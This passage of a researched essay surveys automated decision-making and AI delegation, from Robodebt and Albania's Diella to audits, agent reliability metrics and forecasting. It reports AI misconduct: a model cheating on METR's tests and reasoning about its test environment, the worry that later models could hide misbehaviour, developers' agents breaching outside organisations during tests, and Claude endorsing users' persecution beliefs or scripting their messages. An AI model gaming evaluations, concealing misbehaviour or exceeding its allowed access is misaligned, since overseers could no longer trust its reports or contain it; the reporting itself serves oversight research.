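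The scheme stopped only after a case in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato, a council worker, had no legal basis, and it stopped relying on averages. The court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after getting debt notices. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

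Better software would have avoided Robodebt's mistake, because a program with access to fortnightly payroll records doesn't need to average anything. But any system that judges millions of people will be wrong about some of them, and those people will need a way to find out why and get the decision changed. More advanced AI could make that harder. A person could show a judge what was wrong with Robodebt using simple arithmetic, but even the makers of a large model may not know why it gave someone a high score.

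People were also involved at nearly every stage of both schemes. Ministers approved them, officials defended them, and in the Netherlands judges upheld the results for years. The harm came from government decisions that people had no effective way to get corrected. That fits the second of the three fears, a government that rules through machines, much better than the fear of a machine with its own aims. It doesn't show that such a government is permanent, since courts, journalists and a parliament eventually ended both schemes.

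### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania appeared to go much further than either country. Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, an AI system with the face of a woman in traditional dress, as a minister and put it in charge of public procurement, the contracts that governments award to companies. Rama promised tenders that would be "100% free of corruption". Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. According to DW, the actor Anila Bisha says she agreed to lend her face to the chatbot and never heard that it would become a minister.

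Rama himself described Diella's powers much more modestly. According to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he said that the government was delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* points out that Diella was never going to handle procurement alone.

A year later, Diella had no staff, budget or building of its own. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that the head of the procurement agency described the project as still in development, and that officials had only just finished its technical specifications. In October 2026 the economy minister still spoke of using AI in tenders as a plan, according to Abc News (Albania)'s *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026). The Media and Information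 Agency's government notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives her target as the autumn of the following year. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama has announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes, and that he said people would be able to check the whole process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning".

It is unclear who would answer for a bad decision. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril quotes a decree in which Rama takes responsibility for Diella's "establishment and functioning". But nobody has named a person legally responsible for its decisions on particular tenders. One opposition politician asked whether the police would arrest the programmer, and the opposition has taken the question of legal responsibility to the Constitutional Court.

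Meanwhile, prosecutors put the head of the state agency that built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest. They suspect people at the agency of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this. Still, the case illustrates a weakness in Rama's argument. He says, correctly, that technology has no friends and isn't afraid of reprisals, but the people who maintain it do have friends and can be afraid. Kayser-Bril adds that officials and companies who collude over tenders normally run a risk, while someone who quietly altered the software or its training data might leave no trace.

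So far, Albania has given Diella a title but hardly any decisions to make. If Diella starts scoring bids, its importance will depend on how often officials overrule it.

### Government by agent in the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has more money for this and fewer people who could object. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, has budgeted 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to become what it calls the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. In October 2025 it presented a feature of its public services app that can renew licences and pay bills without the user asking.

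An AI that advises the cabinet does not make the cabinet's decisions. The app does act, but it decides very little, because the law already sets when a car licence expires and what the renewal costs. A resident who turns the feature on has handed over a chore, and would mind only if the app renewed the wrong thing. The app would have much more power if, for example, the state used it to decide who gets a residence permit, since most of the country's people are foreigners who need one to stay.

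Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from the government that runs them. Journalists there can't investigate freely and voters can't replace the rulers, so failures like those in the Dutch scandal could go on for longer or never become public. That is a reason to distrust reports of success, but it isn't evidence that the systems are doing harm.

### Does a human reviewer help?

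Governments usually promise that a person will check what the software decides. Psychologists have found that people tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, a problem called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Those with a mostly reliable computer aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to point out, while those without it missed 3% of the same events.

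Experts also defer to AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, who had trained for years to read such images, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%.

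A reviewer also has to be very accurate to improve a fairly good system. Suppose a program gets 20 out of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer who catches half of those mistakes but wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions removes 10 errors and adds about 10, so the department pays for the review and ends up with about as many errors as before.

People don't always defer, though. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had the caller's account, the family's records and the authority to disagree, while a Dutch official with an unexplained score had much less to work with.

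Time also matters. Spending half an hour on each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly letters would have taken about 270 full-time staff. A national welfare agency can afford that many, but half an hour isn't long enough to get a five-year-old payslip from a café that has since closed.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in 2022 that human review can make matters worse. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms", he examined 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. The promise of review still lets a government adopt a system that would otherwise look too risky, and when something goes wrong, the blame falls on a clerk instead of on whoever chose the system. Green proposes that agencies first show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the planned form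 of review works in tests. The public would then have a say.

This is persuasive about routine sign-off, where someone approves one screen after another, but less so about appeals. Carney got Robodebt right in 2017 because he had a person's payslips and circumstances in front of him, and the legal power to cancel her debt. But he had no way to make the agency apply his reasoning to the next person. A government that wanted human judgement to count could move people from sign-off to appeals and bind itself to follow their findings.

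### What European law asks for

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions that a contract requires, and decisions that national law authorises. All three require safeguards, which for consent and contracts include the right to contest the decision and have a person review it.

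The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency may be able to escape it by having someone click "approve". Courts have narrowed this gap, both in the Dutch ruling on Uber's deactivated drivers and in a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court. The EU court decided that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank that receives the score relies heavily on it. It is still hard for outsiders to prove whether a reviewer made up their own mind.

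The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it helps decide who gets public benefits or who has to repay them. The people overseeing such a system must be competent, able to overrule it and aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. But awareness alone is a weak remedy for that bias. These duties also don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them for this group of systems from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July.

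The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. It would probably have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from past cases, but not Robodebt's division by 26. A law that targets advanced AI can therefore miss the kind of software that has done the most harm to benefit claimants so far. Article 22 applies to automated decisions of any kind.

### What people hand over to chatbots

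Governments chose to trust a machine on behalf of the parents in Eindhoven and the jobless in Brisbane. Individuals also hand over decisions voluntarily. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this, from Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that ordinary users had with Claude in one week of December 2025.

They looked for three ways a conversation could lead someone away from their own judgement. It might distort what they believe, make moral judgements for them, or take over actions that express their values, such as telling a partner that the relationship is over. To protect users' privacy, no researcher read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, and leaving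 many decisions in different parts of life to Claude counted as severe.

Severe cases were rare:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Moral judgements | 0.01% to 0.1% | none found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

(The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so it isn't a share of the severe ones.) Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of the most common kind if it behaved like Claude. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those on software.

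In the worst of these conversations, Claude agreed that spies or relatives were persecuting the user, or wrote every message of a courtship, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait. Some people sent what it wrote and immediately regretted it, typically saying something like "It wasn't me."

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential got better ratings than average. Ratings were below average where people had acted on Claude's words and showed regret, but above average where people had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its model simply to please users could therefore make this worse. Anthropic tested one of the models it uses to score answers in training and found that it neither encouraged such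 behaviour much nor discouraged it.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because with events this rare, a few rating mistakes can greatly distort the result. If Claude wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. The researchers report that over 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, but two people choosing at random among four levels would agree that closely 62.5% of the time. The true rates could also be higher, since someone who regrets a message to an ex-boyfriend may well not go back and tell the chatbot.

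Anthropic was also studying its own product, using its own models to judge the conversations, and it has an obvious interest in low numbers. Nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis on the same conversations. But Anthropic published the awkward finding about ratings, along with its instructions to the judging models, so competitors could run the same test on their own users. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, don't work at Anthropic. They helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they are unlikely to play down the danger.

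The study also measured disempowerment, which is narrower than dependence. By its definition, losing a skill doesn't disempower people as long as they still see the world accurately and act on their values. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't disempowered. A household that couldn't feed itself without its ordering agent wouldn't count as disempowered either, as long as the agent bought what the household wanted.

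### Using it more and liking it less

Americans are handing more small tasks to AI while their opinion of it gets worse. Between April and November 2025, the share who used AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% to 21%, and the share who never did fell from 51% to 38%, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Yet in an early 2026 NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Daily users were about as worried as adults overall (48% compared with half).

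The two trends are compatible, partly because some people use AI only because their colleagues do. People also accept it for some tasks and not for others. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), Americans said which tasks they had used AI for:

| Task | Have done it | Would consider it | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an answer | 60% | 14% | 20% |
| Recipes or cooking advice | 25% | 34% | 35% |
| Health advice | 30% | 22% | 42% |
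| Advice on a personal matter | 25% | 19% | 50% |
| Write an email to someone | 20% | 23% | 52% |

People don't always resist AI most where its mistakes would do the most harm. More of them rule out using it to write an email than to get medical advice, even though bad medical advice can kill and a bad email is usually just embarrassing. Perhaps they mind most when AI speaks in their name. More people use AI for health advice than for recipes, but more also refuse to, so an average level of "trust in AI" would hide this split.

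The Rutgers researchers found that people are fairly comfortable with AI having some role but don't want it to make the final call. That preference is sensible, but a government's promise that a human will sign off meets it, so an agency could satisfy most of the public with a reviewer who changes almost nothing.

### Agents that bargain for their users

Séb Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that people could gain power when they delegate, whereas everything so far assumes that they lose it. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He suggests that everyone could have an AI agent that knows what they want and negotiates for them with companies, officials and neighbours, over things that nobody now has time to negotiate about.

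The argument builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose a bakery could earn an extra €60 by making one delivery at 4 a.m. before a holiday. The noise would bother 40 households, each of which would put up with it for €1. A deal could benefit everyone, since the bakery would gain €60 and the households would lose €40 in total. But if reaching an agreement with each household takes €5 worth of people's time, the talks would cost €200 and no deal would be made. Agents that negotiate for ten cents per household would cut that to €4. The bakery could then pay each household €1.25 and still be €6 better off.

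If this worked for noise, parking, building permits and privacy settings, people would have a say in many matters that a company or council now decides for them. It would also need no central planner, so it would be nearly the opposite of one system running everybody's life. Obadia (2026), in a programme document for ARIA, a British government research agency, similarly imagines agents as "our faithful representatives".

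Someone has to decide who holds which rights before the bargaining starts. In the example, the households get paid only if they have a right to quiet. If the bakery has a right to make noise, the lorry comes anyway and the households get nothing, because quiet is worth €40 to them and they would have to offer the bakery more than €60 to stop it. Easier bargaining makes rights more valuable, which helps only the people who hold them. Courts must also enforce the deals, so the state remains as necessary as before.

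The agents also have to be loyal to their users. Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* of "shadow principals", meaning developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve along with its user's. Meta's Muse can shop at Sainsbury's because the two companies made a deal, and users can't easily tell whether that deal affects what goes into the basket. To haggle well, an agent also has to know the most its user would pay, which the seller would like to find out.

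In a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, one reader of Krier's essay objected that contracts for everything would favour whoever has the best agent, which probably means the rich. A tenant using a free AI agent, for example, would be negotiating against a landlord with an excellent one. Competition might make good agents cheap, as it has with phones, but the side with the better agent would still have an advantage.

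Each side would also need to know who it is dealing with. If one resident ran hundreds of agents that posed as neighbours, forty households could turn into 400 claims for compensation. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes two likely remedies. Users could log in to closed systems, though one person could still run many agents inside them. Or users could prove that they are unique human beings, for instance with biometric data. The second would work better, but it would require the sort of universal identity system that people who fear surveillance most oppose. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* points out that even honest agents could swamp each other with offers.

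In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect a lot to depend on whether agents can work across platforms or only inside one. An agent that can compare every supermarket gives its user some bargaining power, while one confined to a single supermarket's app mostly helps that supermarket sell. A household that can move its agent's records to a competitor in an afternoon can also dismiss a bad agent much as it would a bad accountant. If ten years of its preferences are stuck with one company, it will put up with a lot before starting again elsewhere.

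## How could anyone check what such systems do?

People who let an AI system order a shop's bread or screen its job applicants need to know whether it works reliably, whose interests it serves, and whether they could go back to doing the work themselves. A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. An agent might never miss a delivery and still favour the brands whose makers pay its developer. An honest agent might order the bread so well for ten years that nobody in the shop remembers how to do it without the agent.

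### Small errors in long jobs

Most jobs take many steps, so even a low error rate can ruin them. Suppose an agent arranges a shop's deliveries for the month in 100 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, nobody corrects them, and any one spoils the result, its chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance falls below 50% at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If the agent got each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing all 100 correctly would be about 90%.

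Correction changes these figures a great deal. This table gives the chance that no uncorrected error remains after 100 steps:

| Right at each step | No errors corrected | Half corrected | Nine in ten corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

Correcting nine out of ten errors helps exactly as much as making a tenth as many. At the Stockholm café, the baristas did much of the correcting. Agents are worse at correcting themselves. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors and often failed to recover from the first one. In another system, GPT-4's edits to computer code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of that gap may exist because code that is hard to edit can cause both the first failure and the second.

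Errors also tend to cluster, which can make the simple calculation too pessimistic. An agent might get 1% of its orders wrong across 100 shops. If errors are independent and equally likely at every shop, each shop has a 37% chance of getting through 100 orders without a mistake. But if all the errors come from one shop whose address the agent always misreads, the other 99 shops have none. Anyone checking the agent would need the error rate for each shop as well as the average.

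A test that lasts an afternoon would also miss problems that develop when agents run for months. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, explains that software often condenses an agent's history to save space, and that a safety rule can drop out of the summary because it hasn't come up for a while. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, similarly lost track of the staff handbook it had written.

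### Three scores for one model

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, measures reliability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues compared models' success on software tasks with the time people needed for the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "50% time horizon". This is human working time, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes. A model with a 12-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 12 hours, though it may finish much sooner.

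Few businesses could use a system that fails at half its tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were 4 to 6 times shorter than at 50%. By that ratio, the 12-hour model could complete tasks of only two to three hours, and would still fail at one in five. They had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at 95% success, so any horizon given for the reliability a food supply needs is an extrapolation.

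The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to estimate an agent's reliability on tasks of other lengths in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable on tasks of about ten minutes.

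Ord has since changed his mind. Later analyses fitted a more flexible curve,

chance of success = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where t is the length of the task, s sets the scale, and κ is 1 if the failure rate stays constant. For leading models κ came out between 0.6 and 0.9, which suggests that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. This sounds like good news, but it means that more of the failures come early. With κ at 0.7, the 12-hour model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of under two minutes. The same value makes the 80% horizon about 5 times shorter than the 50% one, which is in the range that Kwa and colleagues measured, whereas a constant failure rate would make it only about 3 times shorter.

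*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that such curves can't show how the failure rate changes during a task, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are so hard that an agent always fails them in the first hour, and the other half so easy that it never fails. Failures across the whole set will then stop after an hour, even though the agent never became more careful. Running the same task many times can show whether the agent's failure rate changes during the task or only appears to because the tasks differ in difficulty.

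Repeated runs are also the obvious way for a buyer to test an agent, but it takes a lot of them. If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 orders therefore takes about 3,000 orders without a failure. A chain with 300 shops could collect that many in ten days, but nearly all of them would be placed on ordinary days, and the agent might still fail when a flood closes the road to the warehouse.

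The tester also has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task doesn't allow. Counting these attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

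The estimates are so far apart partly because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the test's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so reclassifying a few attempts can change the estimate a lot. METR considered none of the three figures robust. Using other evidence, it judged that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors.

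A shop owner faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Anyone who measured only how much food the café threw away would have given Mona's empty food cabinet a perfect score.

### Whose side is it on?

An AI agent can be perfectly reliable and still serve the interests of someone other than its user. The easiest way to check whose interests it serves is to ask the operator, who knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a flattering answer. The operator may also lack complete information. State auditors found that New York City relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that could mean either that agencies had become more open or that they had bought more software.

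Even an honest operator can be wrong about what its system does. In July 2026 OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, about a week earlier, during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. These cases show that an agent can exceed its stated limits without its developer noticing straight away. They are poor evidence of how often a shopping agent would exceed its instructions, because they happened in tests of hacking ability.

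Outsiders can check some systems without the operator's help by posing as ordinary users, as volunteers did when they compared egg prices on Instacart. To test hiring software, researchers could submit two sets of invented applications that differ only in the applicants' names. If the software really advances 50% of one group and 40% of the other, they would need nearly 400 applications in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. This method shows how a system treats people, but it usually doesn't explain why the system treats them that way.

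Testing works only if the system can't distinguish a tester from a customer. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. When researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the cars on ordinary roads, they emitted between 5 and 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Language models can also detect tests. During an evaluation, METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment.

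Logs allow a more direct check. Suppose a shopping agent's log shows 1,000 occasions when it could choose between a sponsor's pasta and an equally good cheaper one, and it chose the sponsor's 900 times. An inspector would have strong grounds to suspect the sponsor's influence, which no single household could detect from its own purchases. But the operator usually keeps the log and could hand over an incomplete one. A full log is also a detailed record of what thousands of families eat, so inspecting it involves monitoring them.

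For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got access to the model's written reasoning and to information about incidents inside OpenAI, including attempts to deceive people or get round restrictions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR might worry more if later models seemed to behave much better, since those models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour. It says the usual tests before release can't rule this out, because that takes deep access to a company's internal systems.

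### New York's audits of hiring software

A law can require a company to let an independent auditor check its software. New York City's Local Law 144 has done this for hiring software since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it, and tell applicants about the tool. The fine can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

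The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking that law.

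For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching employers' and suppliers' websites for these audits. By November 2024 they had found 116, which covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

The ratios above 0.8 were not very reassuring either, because in 83% of audits the auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose that in the example another 100 applicants didn't state their sex, and that all of them were women. The software would then have advanced between 40 and 140 of the 200 women, so the true ratio could be from 0.4 to 1.4. When Gerchick and colleagues made this extreme assumption for each group in turn, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share was 28% when they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data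 resembled the others.

Employers could also publish an audit with little or none of their own data. The law lets auditors pool results from several employers, which can hide bias at one of them, as combined results did in the Stanford study of 156 employers. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which have no connection to how the software treats people.

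Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool if they rely on it alone, give it more weight than anything else, or use it to overrule human judgement. A company that says its recruiters only glance at the tool's score may therefore not need an audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) got its title from this problem, because when an employer has published nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law.

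New York City's consumer and worker protection department is supposed to enforce the city's law on hiring software. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's first two years of enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The staff also posed as members of the public and called the city's hotline to complain about hiring software, but 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told the complaint should go to the employer.

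The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations, which is to be expected if people don't complain. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but, citing a lack of resources, declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so they have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement. But their account of the comptroller's findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

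New York's law gave researchers figures they would never have seen otherwise, including many low ratios, so its failures don't show that audits are useless. A better law could fix most of them by requiring a public register of tools, setting a standard for the data, and giving an agency the staff and the duty to check.

### Who audits the developers?

Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly independent audits for companies that build the most advanced models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits. The law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train.

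The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text than the one Pritzker signed, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must then publish the report, but may black out trade secrets and material that could endanger security.

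These independence requirements are much stronger than the ones New York City's employers face. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the audit checks whether a developer has kept to its own safety framework, not whether that framework is any good. A company that promises only that it "may" consult outside experts can hardly break that promise. Technology trade groups opposed the requirement as premature because there were no certified auditors or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replied that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop them and that the law will encourage people to do so. New York State passed a similar requirement and then dropped it.

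The Illinois law also covers only catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It would not cover an agent that quietly steered millions of households towards more expensive groceries.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single-page document according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, although the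 companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess a company or what makes an assessor independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord answers neither question.

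When no law governs outside assessment, the company being assessed can have a say in what gets published. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and it defends the arrangement as a reasonable way to protect technical secrets. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

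### Could people take the job back?

The most convincing test of whether people can manage without a system is to switch it off. A grocery chain could stop the ordering software at one depot for a day and have staff take shops' orders by phone and plan the deliveries themselves. It would then record how many shops got what they needed, how late the lorries were, and how many mistakes the staff made.

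A one-day test would probably make the fallback look better than it is, because shops still have yesterday's stock and drivers can repeat last week's routes. United Natural Foods took three weeks to restore its main systems after the 2025 attack, so a serious test would run for at least a week at some depots. Some tests would come without warning. Where an interruption could kill somebody, as in a hospital, the software could keep running while staff did the work by hand, and they wouldn't look at its answers until they had finished.

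The staff also need information to work from. A buyer who knows every bakery in the county can't do much if the phone numbers, prices and stock records exist only in the supplier's system. The chain would need its own recent copy, in a form people can read.

Keeping people in practice needn't cost much. Suppose software has let a chain cut its buyers from 20 to two. The chain could train 40 other employees to order by hand and have each do it one day a month. Those 40 working days equal about two full-time jobs, or a ninth of the 18 salaries it saved. In an emergency, it would have 40 people who had done the work within the past month. Even so, competition would probably lead many companies to stop doing this unless a rule applied to all of them.

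Aviation has rules that require pilots to practice flying by hand. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic after ice blocked the sensors that measured its speed. The crew lost control of an aircraft they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator for emergencies that include flying by hand without reliable speed readings.

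Practice has to cover thinking as well as manual skills. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still steer well by hand after years of relying on the autopilot. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. A grocery buyer might likewise remember how to fill in an order form but no longer be able to judge how much bread to order for a wet Saturday.

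Even in aviation, the strictest rules cover the cockpit rather than the office. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world in July 2024, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, largely because it couldn't get its crew-scheduling software working properly again. Its pilots could fly without an autopilot, but the airline couldn't match enough of them to aircraft.

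Other industries have to test parts of their fallback. In North America, the power stations that would restart the grid after a total blackout must prove at least every three years that they can start without outside electricity. Banks and insurers in the European Union must test their plans for computer failures at least once a year. They also need an exit plan for each technology supplier that supports a critical function. This comes close to proving that they could take a task back, although they may move it to another supplier rather than to people.

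Food companies face weaker duties. An EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires larger food producers and wholesalers to plan for backups and recovery, but it doesn't make them show that their staff could run a depot without the software. The EU's AI Act will require that the people overseeing a high-risk system can stop it, but not that anyone can do the system's work afterwards.

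## What limits how fast this could happen?

How much control people keep over AI depends partly on how fast it spreads. With ten years' notice, a country could pass audit laws, hire inspectors and make supermarkets keep trained buyers in reserve, but it could do very little of this in ten months. Researchers who have carefully studied how fast AI will spread disagree by decades.

### AI that builds AI

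The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, each generation builds a better one, and machines soon run much of the economy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says they made the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail. The group never claimed that every detail was likely. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

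The argument starts with programming, because AI research consists largely of writing and running software. AI Futures Project's main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

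The group explained a simple version of its reasoning in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Suppose AI makes a company's programmers u times as fast as they would be without it. The forecasters assume that the extra speed, u − 1, doubles every D months, and Kokotajlo guesses that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The wait in months is then

D × log₂(19/(u − 1))

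and it depends heavily on the starting numbers:

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Wait for a 20-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic employees' average estimate) | 3.5 months | 9 months |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 42 months |
| 1.04 (the low end of METR's measurements) | 5 months | 44 months |

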